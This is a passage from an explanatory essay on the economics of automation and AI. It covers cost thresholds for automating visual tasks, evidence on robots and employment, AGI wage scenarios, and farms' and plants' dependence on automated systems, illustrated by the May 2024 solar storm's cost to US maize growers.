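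Larger employers could profitably automate only somewhat more. For a firm with 5,000 workers, the share was less than a tenth of its visual work. If one system per task could serve the whole American economy, the share worth automating would rise to 88 percent. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen soon, because a supplier would have to persuade thousands of firms to take part, and many would refuse to share the data needed to adapt the system. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by members of the team, predicts a first wave of automation in tasks where it already pays, then a slower phase that depends on cheaper AI or new ways of selling it.

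The 23 percent figure changed fairly little when the researchers varied individual cost assumptions, never rising above 33 percent. With the cheapest system, it reached 49 percent. The cost estimates for very accurate systems are less certain, because the researchers based their formula on systems with an accuracy of 95 percent or less and had to extrapolate for the roughly 40 percent of tasks that needed more. The study also considered only systems that matched a human worker, so it did not cover employers who wanted software to handle the easy cases and pass the rest to a person.

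*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) adds the firm's choice of how accurate a system to pay for, with workers handling whatever the system leaves uncertain. Greater accuracy quickly becomes expensive because, in the 2024 study's formula, halving the error rate takes roughly 320 times as much data. A firm may therefore save money by automating most inspections but lose money if it tries to automate the last few.

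Li and colleagues estimate that firms acting individually would find it worthwhile to automate work accounting for about 11 percent of the pay for visual tasks, mostly through partial automation. The two models treat the choice to automate differently, so the drop from 23 to 11 percent does not mean that AI became less economical in two years. In both models, the share is well below what is technically possible and rises sharply when many firms share one system.

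Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. This is most convincing for a firm that has to pay for the extra accuracy itself. But where a supplier spreads the cost over a whole industry, they find that firms automate the large majority of a task. General-purpose models could have a similar effect if they become accurate enough to use without costly adaptation. A factory that makes unusual parts, which no supplier has photographs of, would still have to pay for its own data or keep its inspectors.

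### What the farmer's calculation leaves out

The tractor example also assumes that the kit works every year for eight years. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that it stops during sowing and costs the farm $50,000. That adds $1,000 a year to the kit's cost on average and moves the break-even point from about 600 hours to about 640. A careful farmer would include this, but she may have no good way to estimate the chance of failure or the loss. The loss depends on what else can do the work that week, and she may have sold the old tractor and let the driver go to help pay for the kit.

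The calculation leaves out other people's gains and losses. If many farms cut their costs, grain may become cheaper. The driver may lose her income, and the government loses any payroll tax that was part of the $25. The combined effect on an economy depends on what else happens to jobs and wages.

A failure that hits many farms together can also cost the public more than it costs the farmers. Suppose 1,000 farms each save $9,060 a year with the same kit, or about $9 million in total. Once in twenty years, a software fault stops the kit on every farm during sowing, and the poor harvest costs food buyers $300 million in higher prices. That averages $15 million a year, more than the farms save together. Buying the kit could still make financial sense for each farmer, because she would pay almost none of the $300 million.

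## What happens to jobs and wages as more tasks are automated

When a farm replaces a driver with a driverless kit, the driver's work is lost, which economists call the displacement effect. The farm's costs also fall, so it may grow more grain and need more people to haul and store it. This is the productivity effect. The reinstatement effect is the new work of installing the kit, answering its alerts and repairing its sensors.

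When machines take over tasks from people, demand for labour falls (the displacement effect). Cheaper production raises demand for labour, because buyers spend what they save on more of the same product or on other things that people help to make (the productivity effect). New tasks that people do better than machines also raise it (the reinstatement effect). *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) shows that automation always lowers labour's share of the value an industry adds, and that new tasks always raise it. Total demand for labour can rise or fall.

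A mediocre machine can be worse for workers than an excellent one, because it can displace as many of them while saving too little to create much work elsewhere. In the earlier packing example, at a wage of $25 an hour, the machine that fills 50 crates an hour displaces the packer but saves the farm only 4 percent, while a machine that fills 65 displaces the same packer and saves 26 percent.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to American growth since 1950. If firms switch to a machine as soon as it becomes as cheap as a worker, the switch adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises later because machines keep improving faster than people, by an estimated 3 percentage points or more a year. The figures are preliminary, and the researchers asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated each year, a measurement they call heroic.

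New tasks for workers don't necessarily appear as fast as automation removes old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute three decades of slower American employment growth to faster displacement of workers by automation, especially in manufacturing, along with slower creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. They infer these effects from industry data and do not count new tasks directly.

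Higher output per worker doesn't guarantee higher wages. In the model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI always raises output per worker, but it raises wages only if AI complements labour enough. Under the model's main assumptions, wages rise while labour's share of income falls. For example, if output rises from 100 to 120 and total wages rise from 60 to 66, the same workers earn 10 percent more, but their share of income falls from 60 to 55 percent.

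### Why farms emptied while factories first filled

Employment in an industry equals its output multiplied by the labour it needs per unit. Employment grows only if output grows faster than labour per unit falls. If a machine halves the labour needed to make a tonne of steel, the industry has to sell more than twice as much steel to employ more people.

When automation reduces the labour needed per unit, the effect on employment depends largely on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose labour is the only cost, wages stay the same, and halving the labour per unit halves the price. With an elasticity of 2, sales quadruple and employment doubles. With an elasticity of 0.2, sales rise by 15 percent and employment falls by 43 percent. If labour is only half the cost, the price falls by only a quarter, and a higher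 elasticity, about 2.4, is needed just to keep employment level.

*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) uses this condition to explain two centuries of American textile, steel and car production. Manufacturing jobs grew along with productivity for a century or more because demand was highly elastic. When cloth was expensive, a family with few clothes bought more each time the price dropped. Once people had enough clothes, they bought little extra cloth when the price fell further, and continued automation reduced employment.

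American makers of broadwoven textiles employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 in 2011. Imports took some of these jobs, especially from the mid-1990s, but Bessen, in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. He notes that the three industries spent more decades adding workers than losing them.

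Demand for food reaches its limit much sooner. If machines cut the labour needed to grow a tonne of grain by 90 percent, people would have to buy ten times as much grain to keep farm employment level. Richer people eat more meat, which takes more grain to produce, but this raises demand for grain nowhere near tenfold. In the United States, agriculture employed 41 percent of the workforce in 1900, 21.5 percent in 1930, 16 percent in 1945, 4 percent in 1970 and 1.9 percent in 2000, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (2005).

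Machines caused only part of the decline in farming's share of employment. The rest of the economy also grew, and better-paid work in towns attracted people whom farms then had to replace. The tomato harvester spread through California after growers lost the braceros, who were Mexican guest workers, so a loss of workers can cause mechanisation as well as result from it. But the remaining farmworkers could not have grown the food without machines.

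Although total demand for food is limited, a single farm or country can sell more by taking customers from others. A grain farm that cuts its costs can rent its neighbours' land, grow more and even hire workers, because its extra output hardly affects the world price. If every large farm does the same, the price falls, which hurts smallholders but helps people who buy their food rather than grow it.

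### The task that limits output

Suppose a worker needs 60 minutes for a batch of fruit, 50 for picking and 10 for checking. A machine that picks ten times as fast cuts the picking to five minutes. The batch now takes 15 minutes, so output rises fourfold. If picking becomes s times as fast, output is multiplied by

60 ÷ (50/s + 10)

Output can never exceed six items an hour, however fast the machine, because checking each item still takes 10 minutes. Checking is now the bottleneck, so improving it raises output much more than it did before. Halving the checking time now raises output by 50 percent, compared with 9 percent before the machine arrived.

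The worker now spends 10 minutes on each batch instead of 60, so output has to rise sixfold to keep employment level. Six workers used to finish six batches an hour. Now one checker can handle all six, as long as machines pick the next batches while she checks. The farm would have to sell 36 batches an hour to keep all six workers. Even if the price fell to a sixth of its old level, a demand elasticity of 0.5 would raise sales only to about 15 batches an hour, enough work for two or three checkers.

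Jones and Tonetti model the whole economy this way. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so unlimited output of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. Economists call the scarce tasks weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American private business had automated no more tasks after 1950, it would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023, even with machines improving at their historical pace. In the fruit example, making the picker even faster would soon stop raising output, but automating the checking would let output grow again.

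If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in the simulation accelerates only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Infinite incomes are impossible, but the result shows that nothing in the model limits growth once machines do every task.

In a related theory, poor work on one task reduces the value of all the others. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces this idea to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the faulty gasket behind the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies it to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, she can give more attention to the rest.

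Suppose a grower divides six hours equally among watering, checking for disease and planning the harvest. The quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and the value of the day's work is the three qualities multiplied together, or 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a machine takes over the watering and does it half as well, the value still rises to 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, because she now has three hours for each remaining task. If the machine waters as well as she did, the value rises to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. The real gain would be smaller, since a third hour of checking plants probably finds less disease than the second.

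Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise labour income, and that indices that simply add up the tasks AI could do overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the order of tasks also matters. If AI can do four consecutive steps in preparing a production schedule, a scheduler may need to check only the final result. If those steps alternate with steps only she can do, she has to take over and hand back the work each time, which uses up much of the time saved.

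Wages also depend on how skilled the automated task was, as Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, drawing on research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work requires more expertise, so wages can rise while employment falls. If a machine takes over the most expert part of a job, more people can do what is left, so employment may rise while wages fall. Self-steering may have this effect on tractor driving, because keeping a straight line all day used to be part of a driver's skill.

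### Robots and jobs in three countries

Most industrial robots use no AI, and studies of them have found different results in different countries. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American commuting zones, areas in which most residents also work, between 1990 and 2007. Some zones specialised in industries that installed many robots, such as carmaking. Zones might also lose jobs for unrelated reasons, so they used robot adoption by the same industries in Europe to isolate the effect of better robots.

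Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers in a US commuting zone lowered the share of the population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, relative to less exposed zones. Other zones gain when robots make goods cheaper. Using a model to account for these gains, they estimated that one more robot per thousand workers nationally lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent.

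Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used a similar method for Germany between 1994 and 2014 and found no effect on total local employment. Robots reduced manufacturing jobs (by about two per robot, according to an earlier version of the study), but growth in business services made up for the loss. Most factory workers stayed with their employers, often in a different occupation. Manufacturing employment fell because firms hired fewer young people. Labour's share of income fell in the regions more exposed to robots.

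In *Robots and Employment* (2024), Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito found that robots increased employment in Japan between 1978 and 2017. They estimated the effect from differences in robot prices. When welding robots became cheaper relative to assembly robots, for example, carmakers had more reason to buy robots than electronics firms did. Across local areas, one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by about 2.2 percent.

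Differences in demand probably explain part of the contrast. Japanese carmakers and electronics firms exported much of their output, and an exporter that cuts its prices can take sales from foreign competitors. Some of the jobs that robots created in Japan may therefore have replaced jobs in the United States and elsewhere. If so, the Japanese result does not show that robots increase employment when every country installs them.

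The studies also measured different changes. Cheaper welding robots encourage firms to automate more welding, but they also cut costs where robots already weld, which raises output without displacing anyone. The American method probably captures more of the cases in which robots take over new tasks. Germany's strong worker representation and training within firms may explain why its factories moved people to other jobs instead of dismissing them.

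There is less evidence on AI itself. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed US Census Bureau data on manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Factories that used AI for production shed workers, bought more robots and became less productive at first. Those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster, but the growth figures leave out factories that closed. The data end before companies began using today's language models and agents.

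The evidence from farms is mostly single cases and cost estimates. Driverless machinery is generally not yet profitable on American grain farms, so any effect on national farm employment is probably still small. Gans points out that jobs can also change in ways that employment figures don't show. The Yokkaichi operators now watch a column whose valves they used to adjust by hand, a change that would not appear in payroll records.

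### When machines can do every task

In all three countries, robots took over some tasks and left the rest to people. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what would happen if AI approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to perform all tasks humans can. Their model ranks tasks by complexity, and machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. On those tasks, one unit of machinery does as much as one worker. Because tasks complement each other, the economy needs some of every task done.

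The table shows the results of their formula for an economy with four machines per worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. The output of one worker without machines is 100.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 percent |
| 40 percent | 250 | 225 | 90 percent |
| 60 percent | 400 | 256 | 64 percent |
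| 80 percent | 500 | 100 | 20 percent |
| All | 500 | 100 | 20 percent |

Wages rise at first because machines free people to concentrate on the tasks that only they can do. Once more than about 55 percent of tasks are automated, too many workers compete for the remaining tasks, and wages fall. At 80 percent, labour is no longer scarcer than machinery, so wages collapse to what a machine earns for the same work, even though only people can do the remaining fifth of tasks.

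More machinery can prevent this. With 16 machines per worker instead of four, the wage at 80 percent automation would be 625. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation, which makes labour less scarce, and investment, which makes it scarcer. Once machines can do everything, the wage is 100 however many machines there are, because adding another worker is just like adding another machine.

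In one set of simulations, wages keep rising if firms automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If machines can do every task after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages fall, then recover from about the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

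### What sets the wage

Restrepo (2025) explains in *We Won't be Missed* that the cost of having a computer do the same work would set wages after AGI, because nobody would pay a person more than that. For physical work, he includes energy in the cost. Suppose a robot picks crops as fast as a person, uses 2 kilowatt-hours an hour, and costs another $1 an hour in computing and wear. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the robot costs $1.40 an hour, so a human picker could earn at most $1.40 an hour. If electricity rose to $1 per kilowatt-hour, the limit would rise to $3 an hour, but food would probably cost more too.

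As computing capacity grows, output grows with it but wages do not, so labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo's figures suggest this could take a while. He puts the economy's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains would have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all computers. Even if computing capacity doubled every year, it would take 16 to 23 years to match the brains' capacity.

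However, comparing computers with brains may greatly overstate the computing power needed to replace people. Korinek and Suh note that a simple sum takes a computer one operation but may take the brain the equivalent of billions. A machine needs only enough computing power for the task, which could be far less than a whole brain uses.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much after AGI as they did before it. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages because Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy in which computers do no work. In the table, the wage after full automation is also no lower than the wage with no automation, but it is far below the peak in between.

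Today's economy already has many machines, so the comparison with the peak may be more relevant to current workers. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly object in *Discussion* that it is unclear whether moving from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers.

The effect on individual workers also depends on what limits automation. If a shortage of computing power holds it back, Restrepo expects workers to move gradually to other tasks and total wages to rise during the transition. If computing power is plentiful and AI's abilities are the limit, firms automate each task as soon as they can, and wages for a skill drop suddenly when the last task that uses it is automated.

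### What land and energy earn

The argument for a zone without AGI assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce inputs. A farming community that wanted to live without AGI would also need land, and automated farms, solar plants and data centres might outbid it. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if other inputs are scarce. He expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the damage.

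Korinek and Suh add to their model an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that receives 10 percent of income. If machines can do every task, and the combined number of machines and workers grows tenfold on the same land, their formula implies that output and land income both rise about eightfold, while wages fall by about 21 percent. If land receives 30 percent of income, which may be closer to farming, land income rises fivefold and wages fall by half. In their simulation with a 10 percent share, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though machines never become able to do every task.

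Energy differs partly from land because people can build more power plants. Owners of existing plants might earn a great deal during a shortage, until new plants bring the price down. The returns last longer for inputs that nobody can reproduce, such as the sunlight falling on a given area or ore in the ground.

Restrepo replies that wages and land income combined would still rise, even without the income from computing. This is reassuring for a farmer who owns her fields, but a hired picker who has only her labour to sell could lose even as the total grows. Whether she benefits would depend on taxes, public ownership or transfers. Restrepo suggests universal payments, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. The picker's labour would also give her less bargaining power, which may have political as well as economic consequences.

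Technical progress could raise wages again. In the table, the productivity of machines and workers stays constant. If AI also automates research and productivity rises, the wage after full automation rises too. Korinek and Suh show that wages can then grow rapidly, but they add that scarce resources would probably limit both research and production eventually. They do not combine automated research and scarce resources in one model.

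The other main assumption is that computing power keeps growing without limit. Thompson and colleagues point out that annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. Better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown, but algorithms also have theoretical limits. If progress in both slows, replacing the last workers could remain too expensive for a long time, even after it becomes technically possible. Thompson and colleagues cite the computer-vision study by Svanberg and colleagues, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for some visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year.

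### Work that might stay with people

Restrepo expects some work to remain human because automating it would not be worth the computing power. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand or become ever more valuable for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. He suggests that food and energy production are bottleneck work, and that crafts, hospitality and live performance may be supplementary. Computers would eventually do all the bottleneck work, but people might keep much of the supplementary work. Their wages would still be limited, because firms would automate the work if wages rose above the cost of doing so.

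Customers may also want a person to do the work, however good the machine is. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose human effort is much of what spectators pay for. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society chooses to keep human, such as those of priests and judges. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after full automation became possible. Some people will pay extra for hand-picked strawberries, but such preferences protect production workers less because few customers care whether a person adjusted the valves at the plant that made their tyres.

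A stronger case for lasting human work in production is that some essential physical task may be impossible to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that many movements easy for people are hard for machines. If machines remain unable to do even one essential physical task, people keep a role in production however much computing power there is. If machines can do every task but some require extremely large amounts of computing power, people keep those tasks only as long as computing power remains limited.

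Checking could be another such task. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that people's capacity to verify AI agents' work will limit growth more than the cost of automation will. Firms could increase the agents' output faster than people can check it, but some of that output would only look valuable. In the fruit example, firms would ship batches that nobody had checked. The argument holds only if machines remain unable to check work reliably, which is more plausible for a ten-year cropping plan than for bruised fruit.

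Even if people are still needed for some essential tasks, many workers may be unable to do them. In an extension of Korinek and Suh's model, people differ in the most complex task they can perform. As automation advances, a shrinking group may earn ever higher wages while everyone else earns no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. If repairing robots were the last essential job on farms, skilled mechanics could become rich, but a former picker would benefit only if she could learn the trade and farms needed another mechanic.

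## What it means to depend on AI for production

Dependence on a system is the loss a producer or population would suffer if the system stopped, given the best fallback available at that moment. The fallback may be people, other machines, stocks or a simpler program. A farmer who sold her old tractor to help pay for a driverless kit depends on the kit more than a neighbour who kept his tractor and can still drive it.

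In symbols, a stoppage of length t costs

D(t) = the smallest of L₁(t), L₂(t), L₃(t), …

where each L is the loss under one available fallback. Waiting for the system to come back also counts as a fallback. Peanut growers in Georgia face this choice if they lose satellite guidance at harvest, according to slides on AgManager.info. They can steer the digging machine by hand and lose about 11 percent of the crop, or wait and lose some of it to the delay. If waiting would cost 5 percent, their dependence on guidance is 5 percent of the crop. If waiting would cost 20 percent, it is 11 percent.

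The loss from a stoppage is rarely proportional to its length. Leaving a coolant valve uncontrolled for ten minutes can spoil a batch. A plant can do without its scheduling program for a morning with very little loss, because everyone already has the day's schedule, but after two weeks that schedule no longer matches the orders or the stock in the tanks. Given time, the plant may also find better fallbacks, such as a contractor from the next county or a retired scheduler who agrees to come back for a month.

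### Three farms

Suppose three farms each have 500 hectares of maize to sow when their driverless tractors stop working. Each crop is worth $1 million. Sowing it half a day late costs about 0.3 percent of that, a week late 4 percent, and three weeks late 24 percent.

One farm uses its driverless tractors every day but has kept two drivers and two tractors with cabs. If the driverless tractors stop working during sowing, the drivers can take over at once and finish in a week for about $3,000 in extra wages. Another farm has sold its tractors with cabs, so it can only wait or call a contractor, who takes a week to arrive and charges $30,000. A third farm has kept drivers and tractors with cabs, but its field maps and implements work only with one supplier's software.

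| Length of stoppage | Kept its drivers | Sold its cabs | Tied to one supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours | $100 | $3,000 | $100 |
| One week | $3,000 | $40,000 | $3,000 |
| Three weeks | $3,000 | $70,000 | $3,000 |

A producer can therefore use AI heavily without depending on it much. The farm that kept its drivers may run its driverless tractors for more hours than the farm without cabs, yet it loses far less when they stop. The $70,000 figure applies only if the contractor is available. If the same fault has stopped every driverless tractor in the area, he will be busy elsewhere, and a three-week wait will cost $240,000.

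The main risk for the farm with only one possible supplier is a higher price, since it loses no more from a stoppage than the farm that kept its drivers. In the earlier tractor example, a kit that works 1,000 hours a year saves $22,500 in wages after the cost of supervision. Once the farmer has paid for the kit, the supplier could raise the yearly fee from $3,000 to nearly $22,500 before going back to a driver became cheaper. Her drivers and cabs limit what the supplier can charge. If she no longer had them, the supplier could ask for much more, and perhaps for things other than money.

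An owner can also depend on AI that she doesn't trust. The owner without cabs may distrust her tractors and check every row on camera, but she still has nobody to drive them. Dependence is also separate from the likelihood of a stoppage. A system that fails once in thirty years can leave its owner with a larger loss than one that fails every month, because frequent failures give an owner reason to keep an alternative.

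### How substitution removes the fallback

A farm's dependence on a machine can grow for years after the purchase, even if the farm never uses it more than in the first season, because the farm gradually loses its other ways of doing the work. Staff are often lost first. A driver who has been laid off and found another job can't come back just for a week when the machine fails.

When a farm replaces its equipment, the new machines may lack a seat or manual controls, because manufacturers have little reason to fit them if hardly anyone drives by hand. In MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars*, Michelle O'Connor, a maize farmer in Minnesota, says her John Deere doesn't even have a switch for planting manually.

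As a farm grows through automation, it can become less able to fall back on its workers, even if none of them leave. If a farm with two drivers expands from 500 to 2,500 hectares using driverless tractors, the drivers can sow only a fifth of the land themselves in the same time. American planting machines have also become wider. Griffin, Knipp and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA*, calculate that a 30-foot planter sows about 16 acres an hour and a 120-foot planter about 64. Satellite guidance helped make such wide planters practical because drivers no longer had to follow a mark in the soil. When guidance fails and the planter has to stop, the wider machine leaves four times as much land unsown every hour.

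Records can also be missing. If the supplier's servers hold the only list of which variety grows where and which fields have had their herbicide, a driver could operate the sprayer but wouldn't know what to put in the tank. Farms also use location data to map yields, analyse their own trials and negotiate leases with landowners, according to farmdoc daily's *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?*.

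Finally, a producer may stop training people to do the work. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that plausible AI output leads managers to believe they have replaced the ability behind it. They hire fewer beginners, and nothing seems wrong while experienced staff remain to catch the errors. The paper collects no new data, and its examples come mostly from software companies. The argument could also apply to plant schedulers and farm managers, who learn largely on the job, since a firm that hires no junior schedulers for ten years will have few senior ones afterwards.

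### Ironies of automation

Skills can fade even in people who keep their jobs. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what happens to process plant operators once a computer controls the plant. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who in practice watches the computer and takes over if it fails.

An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the reading swings around its target. Hand skills deteriorate without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching rather than operating may perform like a beginner. She also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual, and she has no feel for what the plant has been doing. To get that feel, operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over.

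Monitoring an automated system is hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. The computer also makes decisions faster and from more data than the operator can, so she can't check each one and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. A good automatic controller may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the controller no longer can.

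The AI program's moves surprised the Yokkaichi operators, even though they had once adjusted the same valves by hand. Someone who joins the plant next year will have less experience to judge them by. Bainbridge reported the same concern about the automated plants of her day, where former manual operators were monitoring with skills that later generations could not be expected to have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most operator training.

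Her paper draws on earlier experiments and on observation, and it gives no figure for how quickly operators lose their skill. It also predates controllers that learn. But its argument is about what people stop practising, which doesn't depend on how the controller works.

### What doctors lost, or didn't

The best measurements of what people can still do after working with AI come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths that could turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 Polish study of 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. Before their clinics introduced the software, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of these examinations. After they had begun using it routinely, the rate in examinations they did without it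 was 22.4 percent.

That is a drop of about a fifth, but the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of it. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

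| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI period than before it. However, the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one. These doctors also did no better while they had the software, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

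AI may help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors and used existing records.

Together, these studies leave open whether a period of working with AI makes doctors worse without it, and they apply only partly to plants. A doctor with AI still holds the instrument and looks at the same screen all day, so she keeps practising most of the task. The operators in Yokkaichi no longer adjust the two valves at all, and their successors may never do so, which gives them more opportunity to lose the skill. A plant, though, can often fall back on an ordinary controller instead of an operator, and it can let staff practise on a simulator. The medical evidence makes fading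 skill a reasonable concern in factories, but it can't show how much skill a plant would lose.

### The solar storm of May 2024

Satellite guidance is a simpler technology that involves no AI, but it took over a task from people, and American farmers then changed their equipment to suit it. The Gannon storm, the strongest geomagnetic storm in 20 years, tested their dependence on it. The storm began on 10 May 2024, when material thrown out by the sun reached the Earth.

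The storm disturbed the layer of charged particles in the upper atmosphere that satellite signals pass through. A planter has to stay within a few centimetres of its line, but GPS World's *Analysis of geomagnetic storm shows need for mitigation during ionospheric disruptions* reports position errors of up to 70 metres for standalone receivers in the central United States.

Reports of lost guidance began in North Dakota at about 3 p.m. Chicago time and later came from states further south. Farms had poor signals for about four hours that day and continued to have trouble over the next two days. Some tractors lurched back and forth, according to *Powerful solar storms are a nightmare for farmers*, and their drivers had to steer by hand or stop. MPR News reports that many farmers first suspected a fault in their own machine. On Saturday morning, a John Deere dealer in Kansas and Nebraska advised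 customers to switch off their high-precision correction signal, according to Construction Equipment's *Solar activity knocks out GPS*.

The stoppage came in a bad week because wet weather had already delayed planting in several states. Griffin and colleagues argue that farms there had no spare planting capacity left.

Farmers with older equipment mostly carried on. Newman (2024), in *How May's Geomagnetic Storms Impacted 2024 Planting Season*, collected accounts from readers of a farming magazine. While the signal was down, John Holles in Minnesota used his row markers, which are arms on the planter that scratch a line in the soil for the driver to follow on the next pass. His automatic row shut-offs, which prevent double sowing, did not work, but he said "we didn't have them 20 years ago either". In Kentucky, Nate Yoder's guidance drifted more than 30 feet off while he was spraying a field,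 and he had to make an extra pass to be sure of covering it all. By the next morning, the error exceeded 60 feet.

*Manage Effects of Solar Storms* (Miller, 2024) explains that farmers without markers could still plant by steering manually, if they accepted crooked rows and did without a map of what they had sown. Some may have waited anyway to avoid wasting expensive seed by sowing the same ground twice. Farmers reported more trouble with correction signals from single radio towers and the free government service than with those from networks of ground stations and paid satellite services.

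Farms were far more exposed than a generation earlier. Since 2000, disturbances of comparable strength have occurred on six days during the peak planting weeks. Four of those days were in 2005, when automated guidance steered machines on less than 20 percent of planted land. The other two were during the Gannon storm, when the share was about 70 percent. Terry Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University, says in *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* that the machines are now so big that farmers can't operate them without satellite guidance.

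### What the storm cost

Nobody counted the acres that went unsown, so Griffin and colleagues estimated the loss for one representative farm in each state and scaled it up. In Illinois, a 40-foot planter travelling at 6.25 miles an hour, with 30 percent of the time lost to turning, refilling and other tasks, sows 21.2 acres an hour, so a four-hour stop leaves 84.8 acres unsown.

The planter then needs four extra hours at the end of the season. The loss is therefore the difference in yield between land sown on 10 May and the same area sown when the farm finishes. Maize sown in the week of the storm reaches 98 percent of its potential yield, compared with 94 percent a week later, 84 after two weeks and 74 after three. The average yield in Illinois is 203 bushels an acre, so a three-week delay costs

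84.8 acres × 203 bushels × (0.98 − 0.74) ≈ 4,132 bushels

At $4 a bushel, the farm loses $16,526. If it finishes only one week later, it loses $2,754.

About 34 percent of Illinois's 71,123 farms, or 24,054, use satellite guidance. Nobody knows how many of these had a vulnerable correction signal, so Griffin and colleagues assume either 25 or 75 percent did, which gives 6,014 or 18,040 affected farms. They repeat the calculation for 12 states and for a smaller, 30-foot planter.

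| Share of guided farms affected, and planter | One week's delay | Two weeks | Three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent, 30-foot | $70 million | $247 million | $424 million |
| 25 percent, 40-foot | $94 million | $329 million | $565 million |
| 75 percent, 30-foot | $212 million | $742 million | $1,272 million |
| 75 percent, 40-foot | $282 million | $988 million | $1,695 million |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The delay accounts for a factor of six, the share of farms for a factor of three, and the width of the planter for a factor of four-thirds. Griffin's *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn* traces the widely quoted $500 million to an early assessment; the closest estimate in the table is $565 million. MPR News' figure of more than $1 billion is possible only if most guided farms were vulnerable and finished planting two or three weeks late. MPR News also gives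 an average loss of $17,000 per affected farm, but the calculation gives roughly that loss for an Illinois farm with the larger planter and the longest delay.

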